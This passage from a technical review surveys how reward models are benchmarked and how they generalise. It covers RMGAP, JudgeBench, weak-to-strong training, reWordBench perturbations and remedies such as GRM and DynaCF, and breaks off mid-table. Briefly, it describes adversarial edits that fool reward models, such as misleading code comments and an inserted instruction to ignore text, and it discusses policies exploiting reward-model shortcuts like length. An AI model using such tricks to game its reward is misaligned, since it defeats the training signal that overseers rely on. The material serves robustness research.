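*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can change its ordering when the user wants something different. Zhou and Li start from 1,097 prompts and collect four answers to each from a pool of seven language models. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then writes four new prompts, each suited to one of the answers. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt requests a precise legal definition and suits a terse, formal answer, while another describes a safety workshop for teenagers and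 suits a long, casual one. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes twelve prompts for every four answers.

A reward model that always favors long or tidy answers cannot do well on this test, because the best of the same four answers changes with the prompt. A language model wrote each prompt to make one of the answers the best, and that answer is labeled correct. Two other models reviewed the items and people inspected a 20% sample, but actual users might still choose differently.

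Qwen3-235B, a large general language model prompted to rank all four answers at once, was the most accurate of 24 configurations, picking the right answer 49.27% of the time. The best ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was nearly as accurate at 49.16%. It was also much more stable, giving the same complete ranking for all three wordings of a request 58.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% for Qwen3-235B.

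Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 42.0% on the reasoning part, its lowest result in any domain. But Zhou and Li had verified that the maths and code answers were correct, so these items measure whether a reward model can match a style of explanation to a request, not whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How the answer format changes the chance level

Accuracy falls along with the chance level when a reward model has to choose among four answers instead of two. On one set of answers in RMGAP, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four only 49.2% of the time. If the three comparisons with the right answer were independent, the second figure would be 34%. It is higher because all three comparisons use the same score for the right answer, so a score high enough to beat one wrong answer is more likely to beat the others.

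Chance is harder to define for generative judges, which are language models that read the answers and write a verdict. Many of them favour whichever answer comes first, so Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as an error. A judge that guesses at random each time is right in both orders only 25% of the time, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. The small model Mistral-7B picked the first answer in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.4%. A score below 50% on JudgeBench is therefore often a sign of inconsistency and need not mean that the judge favours wrong answers. Reward models score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them and their chance level is 50%.

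*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of legal answers, also tests each pair in both orders but averages the two results. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 50% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and right in only one on 30%. It would score 50% under the JudgeBench rule and 65% under averaging.

A similar problem arises when testers adapt a best-of-four test for judges that compare two answers at a time. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 item into three comparisons, and the judge has to get all three right. This doesn't change the result for a reward model that gives each answer a fixed score, but a judge that guesses at random on each comparison would succeed only 12.5% of the time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a generative judge, cautions that its pairwise results on RM-Bench are not directly comparable with those of scalar reward models,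 which output a number.

### Scores then and now

| Test | Chance for a scalar reward model | Best early score | Best recent score | Maths or reasoning part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 89.0% | 97.8% | 97.3% early |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 70.1% | 96% | 71.4% early (maths) |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 80.9% | 93.3% | 89.8% early, 96.3% recent (reasoning) |
| RewardBench 2 | 25%, except for Ties | about 78% | 85.7% | about 85% early, 93.5% recent (maths) |
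| RMGAP | 25% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% (reasoning, best scalar model) |

The early RewardBench 2 score is from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was among the leaders of the initial ranking according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). The recent RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench scores come from *Open Rubric System* (2026), which introduces OpenRS, a generative judge that compares answers using criteria written for each case. The paper's overall JudgeBench score weights the four domains equally, while Tan and colleagues weight every pair equally. This difference changes the result by less than a point.

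The recent RewardBench and RM-Bench scores come from Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a results website that credits both to a version of the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Open Rubric System* reports that this model family scores 92.8% on RM-Bench overall and 86.5% on its hard comparisons, where the 2024 leader scored 46.6%. Wizwand also lists a score of 92.1% on RewardBench 2, but this may not be an average over all six domains.

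### Scalar reward models against judges that reason

On JudgeBench, the five scalar reward models in the original comparison scored between 59% and 64%. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 56.6%. The best result came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and the advantage depended on the kind of question:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
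| Best scalar reward model in each column | 63.0% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 80.9% |

More reasoning helped a lot on questions that can be worked out, but much less on questions that require recalling a fact. If anything, the comparison understates the judges' advantage, because only the judges could lose points by contradicting themselves.

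The prompt has these judges write their own answer before comparing the two candidates. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and the other models they tested also had similar overall scores on the two tasks. A reasoning judge therefore partly works as another solver, and it may fail on problems it can't solve. The two scores differ more within domains. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the maths pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

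*Open Rubric System* allows a closer comparison, between a scalar reward model and a generative judge that both use the language model Qwen3-8B:

| Part of the test | Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | OpenRS (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 67.3% | 90.5% |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 77.0% | 92.9% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 49.1% | 26.9% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 96.4% | 54.2% |

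The two systems differ in their training and in whether they write before judging, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference in their scores. The generative judge scores much higher on maths and reasoning but much lower on the other two parts. Malik and colleagues report a similar but milder pattern for larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths and 80.5% on focus, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.6% and 98.4%. The scalar model had the higher average, 84.1% to 79.5%, but Gemini would have been the better choice for ranking maths solutions.

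Weak models are not good judges even when they write out their judgements. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters that apply written criteria average about 48% to 54% over five domains of RewardBench 2. Larger and more elaborate judges roughly match the best scalar models on average. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that its judge, built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, has a mean score of 86.2% over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 85.6% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

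### Familiar questions and old answers

A fixed test may contain questions much like those a reward model learned from. RM-Bench takes its maths prompts from MATH, which also supplied some of ArmoRM's training data, and RMGAP takes some of its prompts from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty common tests of language models, but outsiders cannot check them against private training sets. Unpublished prompts also become public when the test is released.

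Developers can also tune a reward model to a test without training on its items. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models without using RewardBench 2 to guide the work, and found that these models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench were fairly closely correlated. The correlation was weaker for other developers' reward models, which suggests that some of those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

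The answers in these tests also go out of date. GPT-4o wrote the standard JudgeBench pairs and nearly all of RM-Bench, and every model in the RewardBench 2 pool dates from 2024 or earlier. A developer who trains a policy in late 2026 needs a reward model that can order that policy's answers, which may contain different and subtler mistakes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem under the name "future-proofing".

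A reward model's average score can obscure a weak domain, even on a test that is new to the model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench, with 95.7% on safety and 54.5% on code. Without safety, its average would have been 61.5%. But single domains often contain few response pairs. JudgeBench has 98 reasoning pairs, so the gap between the two best scalar models on them, 69.4% and 66.3%, is only three pairs.

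Rankings also change from test to test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats the Qwen3-8B version by about ten points on RM-Bench and six on RewardBench 2, but loses to it by two points on the pairs in RMGAP. Results for implicit reward models also conflict. Liu and colleagues trained DPO models and scalar reward models on the same preferences, using four datasets. For all four, the DPO models scored 2 to 5 points higher on RM-Bench, provided the reference model was available for the calculation. On RMGAP, a scalar reward model from the Tulu 3 family ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, while its DPO counterpart ordered 55.4% correctly. Another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, addresses the separate question of whether a higher score on any test leads to a better policy.

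None of these tests can score self-consistency as they stand, because a vote needs many samples and each item contains only a few selected answers. On JudgeBench, a vote between one right answer and one wrong answer is always a tie. On RewardBench 2, a vote can pick the wrong answer. One maths item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute and scalene, but all three wrong answers say obtuse, so the right answer would lose by three votes to one. The researchers chose that ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes the mistake. To compare votes with reward models, a tester has to sample many new answers to each question from one policy and apply both methods to the same answers.

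## Experiments that change the distribution on purpose

To find out why a reward model does badly on unfamiliar inputs, researchers can start with answer pairs on which they know its accuracy, change something specific about the pairs, and measure its accuracy again.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues ran one of the first of these experiments in 2023. They used a small OpenAssistant reward model, with a text to summarise as the prompt and two summaries as the answers. Besides translating the prompts and the answers separately, they translated both together, and they measured calibration as well as accuracy. The figures for translated text are averages over the three languages:

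| Prompt | Answers | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The fall to 65.7% came from translating the answers, although the survey by Liu and colleagues attributes it to random word changes. Clumsy translation may have caused some of the fall, since it can make a good summary harder to tell from a poor one.

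Calibration error is the difference between the reward model's accuracy and its confidence, which is the probability implied by the score gap. If its confidence averages 80% over a group of pairs but it orders only 65% of them correctly, the error for that group is 15 points. Translated answers therefore made the reward model less accurate and more overconfident.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could raise gradually. When they scrambled the answers lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they scrambled them heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. The reward model was most misleading on answers that still looked fairly normal. (With heavy scrambling, as the paper notes, it is unclear whether the original labels still hold.)

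Scrambling the prompts mattered much less. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. Checking a summary for errors requires the source text, so this reward model was probably scoring the summaries largely by how they read.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two scores alone, using

energy = −log( exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) )

which is high when both answers score low. The AUROC for telling translated inputs from English ones was 0.73 when only the answers were in another language and 0.63 when only the prompts were, with 0.5 as chance. This is too weak for a dependable alarm. One reason may be that energy depends on the absolute level of the scores, which training on comparisons leaves undetermined.

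### Explicit and implicit rewards

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether the implicit reward from DPO generalizes as well as an ordinary, explicit reward model. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs from UltraFeedback, Arena or HH-RLHF, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

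On familiar data, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Across the paper's five settings with shifted data, the implicit model was about 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training set would not have seen this difference.

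Those datasets differ in many ways, so Lin and colleagues added two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of people. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them using UltraFeedback's protocol. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests. The first test is less clean because it also changes the answers, since summaries of news articles read differently from summaries of Reddit posts.

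Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward does worse because it depends on the policy's ability to generate answers, which may be harder to learn than telling two answers apart. Their result agrees with the one on RMGAP, where the DPO model did worse than its scalar counterpart, but not with the one on RM-Bench, where DPO models did better. Lin and colleagues did not test maths or code.

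They also used each kind of reward model to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Training on one preference dataset and testing on another

Le and colleagues ran the most extensive of these experiments in 2026. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. The small model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are.

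First, they train a small reward model, the teacher, on the gold labels for half of a dataset. The teacher then estimates the probability that the first answer is better for each pair in the other half, and a larger reward model, the student, learns from those probabilities alone. For comparison, they also train the larger model directly on gold labels. The teachers are Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the students are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

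They use three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each student learns from one dataset and then takes the tests of all three in its category, without seeing any examples from the other two. The datasets are less alike than their categories suggest:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Mean length of preferred answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
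| Anthropic Helpful | Human choices between two answers | 162 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded judgements by several people | 565 | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings on several criteria | 182 | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Human choices between two answers | 149 | 38 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choices of the safer answer | 61 | 82 |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 137 | 47 |

The paper measures three differences in ranking accuracy:

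- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they were trained on.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset.
- Net transfer is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to the teacher, on the original dataset.

The third measure matters for methods such as SEAM, in which the large model writes reasons for a judgement and the small model picks the label. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, SEAM's student beat its teacher on Anthropic Helpful by 9.95 points, the best result of any method. But on HelpSteer3 the student scored 58.4% and the teacher 74.0%, a loss of 15.67 points, so SEAM's net transfer was −5.72.

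Gains can also be positive when accuracy is low. The plain student, trained on HelpSteer3 with no special method, had a raw gain of 1.7 points and an out-of-distribution gain of 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful. Yet its accuracy was 75.7% on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, which is not far above chance.

### How much of the loss comes from weak labels?

It would be natural to blame the small teacher's mistakes for that 54.4%. The large models trained on gold labels show that they are only part of the explanation. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

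| Gold labels from | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, a model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels was still 11.7 points less accurate than one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Le and colleagues use this comparison to split the student's total shortfall on a new dataset in two:

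shortfall = (gold labels from the new dataset − gold labels from the old one) + (gold labels from the old dataset − weak labels from the old one)

Each term is a large model's accuracy on the new dataset after training on those labels. Averaged over every pairing of datasets and both model families, the first difference is 5.22 points and the second, for the plain student, is 1.15 points, for a total shortfall of 6.37. About four-fifths of that shortfall would therefore have remained even if the labels from the original dataset had been perfect.

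The average loss of 5.22 points combines a loss of about 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness datasets, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. Sometimes the loss is negative, meaning that a model trained on other data did better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, while those trained on Anthropic Harmless and RAIL scored 92.6% and 96.5%. An unfamiliar dataset is therefore not always harder for a reward model, and training on a dataset does not always give the highest accuracy on it.

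### Anchoring the representations

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset pulls the large model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset, at the cost of more general ones. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and penalises the student for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance

The distance is the mean squared difference between the two models' hidden states (the numbers inside the network) in the last layer, taken over the tokens of both answers. λ was 0.0001. The frozen copy is needed only during training, where it added about 14% to the time of one representative run.

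With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with gold labels from HelpSteer3. Across all pairings, it cut the part of the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The total shortfall fell from 6.37 points to 5.45, because the other 5.22 points were not due to weak labels.

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of the three measures. It clearly failed when Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where the small teacher scored 59.4% and the much larger student with ANCHOR scored 56.8%. Changing the penalty's strength or layers did not fix this. Even the large model trained on gold labels scored only 58.4%, so preserving representations cannot make up for a mismatch between two datasets. Some of the paper's smaller gains are also hard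 to distinguish from noise, since the standard deviation over three training runs was as high as 0.77 points.

The evidence for the explanation is mixed. When Le and colleagues froze the HelpSteer3-trained Llama models and fitted a simple linear classifier to their representations, the classifier was more accurate with ANCHOR on all three helpfulness datasets. But a penalty stronger than the one used for the best student kept the representations closer to the original and lowered accuracy. Penalising movement in the model's weights instead of its representations worked better on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful.

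Le and colleagues say they have not shown that representation drift is the only cause, and that their tests mix several kinds of shift. Some of the 5.22 points may therefore come from disagreement between the two sets of labellers.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

Wu and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the labels and editing the text. Their benchmark, reWordBench, applies 28 kinds of edit to items from RewardBench, each meant to leave the better answer better. Swapping the formats of the maths answers was one of them. They tested ten reward models from near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024, seven scalar and three generative. The table gives results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and the range over all ten:

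| Edit | Text changed | Before | After | After, all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the prompt by shifting each letter two places | Prompt | 91% | 60% | 19–80% |
| Put the better answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | 91% | 82% | 44–87% |
| Add typing errors from neighbouring keys | Both | 91% | 87% | 66–90% |
| Mark each line of right code "# bad" and of wrong code "# good" | Answers | 93% | 22% | 10–63% |
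| Mark every line of both answers "# bad" | Answers | 93% | 93% | 60–99% |
| Append the other answer's code where it will never run | Answers | 93% | 15% | 13–81% |

The most informative pair of edits involves code comments, which have no effect on what a program does. When both answers carried the same comment, the Skywork model's accuracy did not change, but when the comments differed, it chose the wrong program 78% of the time. So the reward model was using the comments as evidence of quality, and its errors were not simply a result of unfamiliar text.

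Fluent paraphrases lowered the same model's score more than typing errors did, from 91% to 75%. This may seem surprising, since a paraphrase looks like normal text. Part of the drop may have occurred because the paraphraser, Llama-3-70B, removed real differences between the answers. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

The edits also changed which reward model was best. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

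Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer with a human rating s and a paraphrase of that answer, the loss is

(score − s)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

With α = 10, the average drop in accuracy caused by editing RewardBench's harder chat items shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, although the training included none of the other 27 kinds of edit. Accuracy on the edited items rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the unedited items fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On the safety items, the standard reward model was more accurate both before and after the edits. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a judge preferred the robust model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

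### Solutions without their question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models score solutions to maths problems with the question deleted. If a reward model judges whether a solution answers the question, deleting the question should make that judgement nearly impossible. The models they tested estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Most are process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and for those the researchers used the score at the last step.

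They deleted the question, replaced it with one from another problem, changed its numbers, or cut out parts of the solution. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and it also changed the ranking of the sampled solutions less than the other edits they compared. To see the effect on selection, they had Llama-3.2-1B write eight solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. These are average accuracies over four maths benchmarks:

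| What the reward model received | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question and full solution | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without selection, the policy scored 24.8%. The outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score, therefore kept about 70% of its benefit without the question, and the process reward model kept about three-quarters. With a wrong question, both did slightly worse than no selection.

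Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem, but the results support a weaker claim. A written solution often repeats the question's numbers and goal, so a reward model can recover much of the question from it. A reward model should also lower its score when the question's numbers change, because the old solution is then wrong. Substituting a different question removed the reward models' entire benefit, so they do compare the question and the solution when they have both. For the outcome reward model, deleting the question did as much harm as deleting half the solution.

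These reward models rank solutions mostly using information in the solutions themselves, so a neat, coherent solution to a misread problem could still score well, especially if it restates the misread version of the problem.

### Do prompts or answers matter more?

LeVine and colleagues found their reward model more sensitive to changes in the answers than to changes in the prompts, and the results with deleted questions suggest the same. But in Wu and colleagues' test, encrypting the prompt lowered the accuracy of one reward model, GRM-Llama3-8B, from 92% to 19%, whereas marking both answers "# bad" lowered it by only about 7 points.

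These results conflict less than they seem to, because both answers in a pair share one prompt. Suppose that a score is made up of three parts:

score = a(prompt) + b(answer) + c(prompt, answer)

Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels a(prompt), so a new prompt can change the order only through c, which measures how well the answer fits the prompt. The b term depends only on the answer. If it is large, as it seems to be for summaries and worked solutions, a reward model can order most pairs correctly without seeing the prompt. A misleading prompt can still cause errors, because it can make c favour the worse answer. Changes to the answers affect b directly, but they do little harm if they shift both scores equally, as the "# bad" comments did for most models.

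The sizes of these changes are also hard to compare, because no common scale covers both a translated summary and an encrypted question. The word-scrambling test comes closest to a fair comparison, because LeVine and colleagues changed words in prompts and answers with the same probability. Changes to answers mattered more in that test, but it covered only one small reward model and one task. Low sensitivity to prompts can also be a weakness. On a test like RMGAP, where the best of the same four answers depends on the prompt, a reward model that ignored the prompt could do no better than chance.

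### Harder mathematics

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports results on ProcessBench, which asks a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a solution. Human experts marked the steps. The four sets of problems run from grade-school maths (GSM8K) to olympiad level, and scores are out of 100:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
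|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

Skywork-PRM-7B was 23 points ahead on GSM8K, the easiest set, but slightly behind on the two hardest. Choosing between the two models by their GSM8K scores would therefore have meant picking the worse one for olympiad problems.

This test doesn't isolate difficulty, though. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates two shifts that affect process reward models: harder questions, and steps written by a different or larger model. Harder questions tend to have longer and less familiar steps, so the two shifts usually occur together.

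Reward models trained on easier problems can still be useful on harder ones. In the ProcessBench results, a small reward model trained only on MATH beat the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model on both of the hardest sets. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes another experiment, in which researchers trained process reward models on easy problems and used their scores to weight self-consistency votes on hard ones. This improved performance by 8–10% over a plain majority vote.

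More recent work examines the order of answers separately from the size of their scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On hard maths problems, where only 17% of the policy's answers were correct, the model still separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.89), but its average estimate was 0.28. The developers had calibrated the probabilities on answers of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to the hard problems. Such overestimates would not affect best-of-N if they left the order of answers to each problem unchanged. But in reinforcement learning that uses the probability as the reward, wrong answers would receive too much reward.

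## Experiments with remedies

Testing a remedy can also help identify what caused the errors. If a reward model orders unfamiliar answers better after its developers change one part of its training, that part was probably contributing to the errors. But a new method often also uses more data, a larger teacher or more computation, and any of these could explain the gain. The test may also resemble the remedy's training data, and a better ordering doesn't guarantee a better policy.

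### Keeping the language model's features

The layer that produces a reward model's score, called the reward head, starts with random weights. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, suspect that training through this random head distorts features the language model had already learned, and that the damage is worst on unfamiliar inputs. Representation anchoring starts from a similar suspicion. Their method, GRM, needs no frozen copy of the model. It keeps the original output layer, which predicts text, alongside the reward head, and trains both on the same hidden states:

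loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the simplest version, the text loss is −log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x)), which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer. The hidden states therefore have to stay useful for generating text while they become useful for scoring it.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested it on held-out pairs and on two unfamiliar sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chat answers). The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent:

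| Method | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Frozen features | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
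| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM helped more on the unfamiliar sets than on the familiar one, as the explanation predicts. But freezing the features entirely gave the lowest accuracy, so the original features alone are not enough. The ensemble, which combines the scores of three ordinary reward models, achieved about half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs and slightly more than GRM's gain on MT-Bench. Combining scores reduces errors that differ between training runs but does not protect features, so some of the original failure probably came from such errors.

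The results on maths and code were inconsistent. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, GRM made almost no difference to Gemma-2B trained on 400,000 pairs (65.2% against 65.3%), but it raised Mistral-7B trained on 40,000 pairs from 57.9% to 78.6%. Label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, raised the same Mistral model to 79.7%.

All these methods used the same preference pairs, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, GRM's text loss also trains the model a second time on the chosen answers. A better control would apply the text loss to unrelated text. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from preserving features rather than from extra training on good answers.

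Yang and colleagues also tested whether the gain extended beyond ordering answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label 20,000 pairs, then trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those labels. In best-of-N with up to 405 samples, the answers selected by the 7-billion-parameter GRM gained about 1.5 points on the gold scale, against 0.5 for the ordinary model. They then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With ordinary reward models, the gold score soon began to fall while the reward model's own score kept rising, whereas with GRM both rose. However, the gold model had been trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so the prompts and the standard of preference stayed familiar and only the policy's answers shifted.

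### Limiting extreme scores

The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero. A pair already in the right order has a loss of 0.13 if the score gap is 2 and 0.02 if it is 4, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening gaps that are already wide enough. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so one way to widen a gap is to make those numbers larger. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the resulting spread in the size of hidden states is the main reason reward models fit their training data at the expense of unseen data.

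Their remedy adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. One very high score makes the sum large, so the penalty discourages outliers. It does not directly limit the gap within a pair, since scores of 10 and −10 also sum to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every score could also make the sum zero, without changing any ordering. If the penalty improves ranking accuracy, it must do so indirectly, by changing what the network learns during training.

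The tests are better designed than most because they vary prompts and answers separately. The four test sets cover every combination of familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. A single gold reward model supplies every label, so disagreement between groups of labellers can't explain a drop in performance. Hong and colleagues report that the penalty helped on all four sets. On real data, it improved accuracy on complex tasks in RM-Bench by more than 5% over the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

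Reinforcement learning with the more robust reward model also changed the policy. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40% shorter, and its win rate rose by 7%. This suggests that the plain reward model had been rewarding length. If so, the penalty may have worked partly by weakening that shortcut. To show that the size of the hidden states is the cause, one would have to limit that size directly, without constraining the sum of the scores, and see whether the same gains appear.

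*BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty at several strengths but left it out of the final training method. The penalty applied to the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

### Removing shortcuts

To stop a reward model from relying on length or formatting, a developer first has to tell shortcuts from real signs of quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this with a bottleneck, which trains the model's internal representation to predict preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the input. This can remove details unrelated to the labels, but it is less clear how it would remove a shortcut that predicts them. In the earlier puzzle example, neatness predicts the training labels exactly as well as correctness does, so the bottleneck provides no basis for keeping correctness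 and discarding neatness.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, look for shortcuts in the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt. They split the gap between two answers in two:

total gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap measures how much higher the reward model would score one answer than the other without the prompt, and the prompt-related gap is what the prompt adds. If the total gap is 2 and the prompt-free part is 1.5, three-quarters of the preference doesn't depend on the prompt. Ordinary training widens the total gap, but may do so only by widening the prompt-free part. Mao and colleagues therefore give priority to training pairs with a small prompt-free gap, which the reward model can't order confidently from the answers alone.

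Mao and colleagues test their method on a dataset in which the chosen answer is longer in 80% of pairs and shorter in 20%. A reward model that measured only length would order 80% of the pairs correctly, so the informative figure is accuracy on the other 20%. A second dataset adds pairs with adversarial prompts. The researchers report that their method learns more generalisable preferences and reduces existing bias. But the method gives priority to pairs with a small prompt-free gap, which are often pairs the model is still unsure about, and concentrating on those can help any classifier. A fair control would give priority to pairs with a small total gap. A prompt-free preference can also be legitimate, since a contradiction in a proof is a fault whatever the question was.

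Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, identify shortcuts by checking how the reward model reacts to edited answers. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen answer with less formatting, filler or self-assurance. In maths answers the rules must keep every number. During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions, and the method calculates

sensitivity = average change in the gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the order

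weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the extra penalty for reversals. The weight then multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 0.9 points, and by only 0.4 once its headings and bullet points are gone. The change is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as one whose gap survives the edit.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, with and without the weights:

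| Test | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
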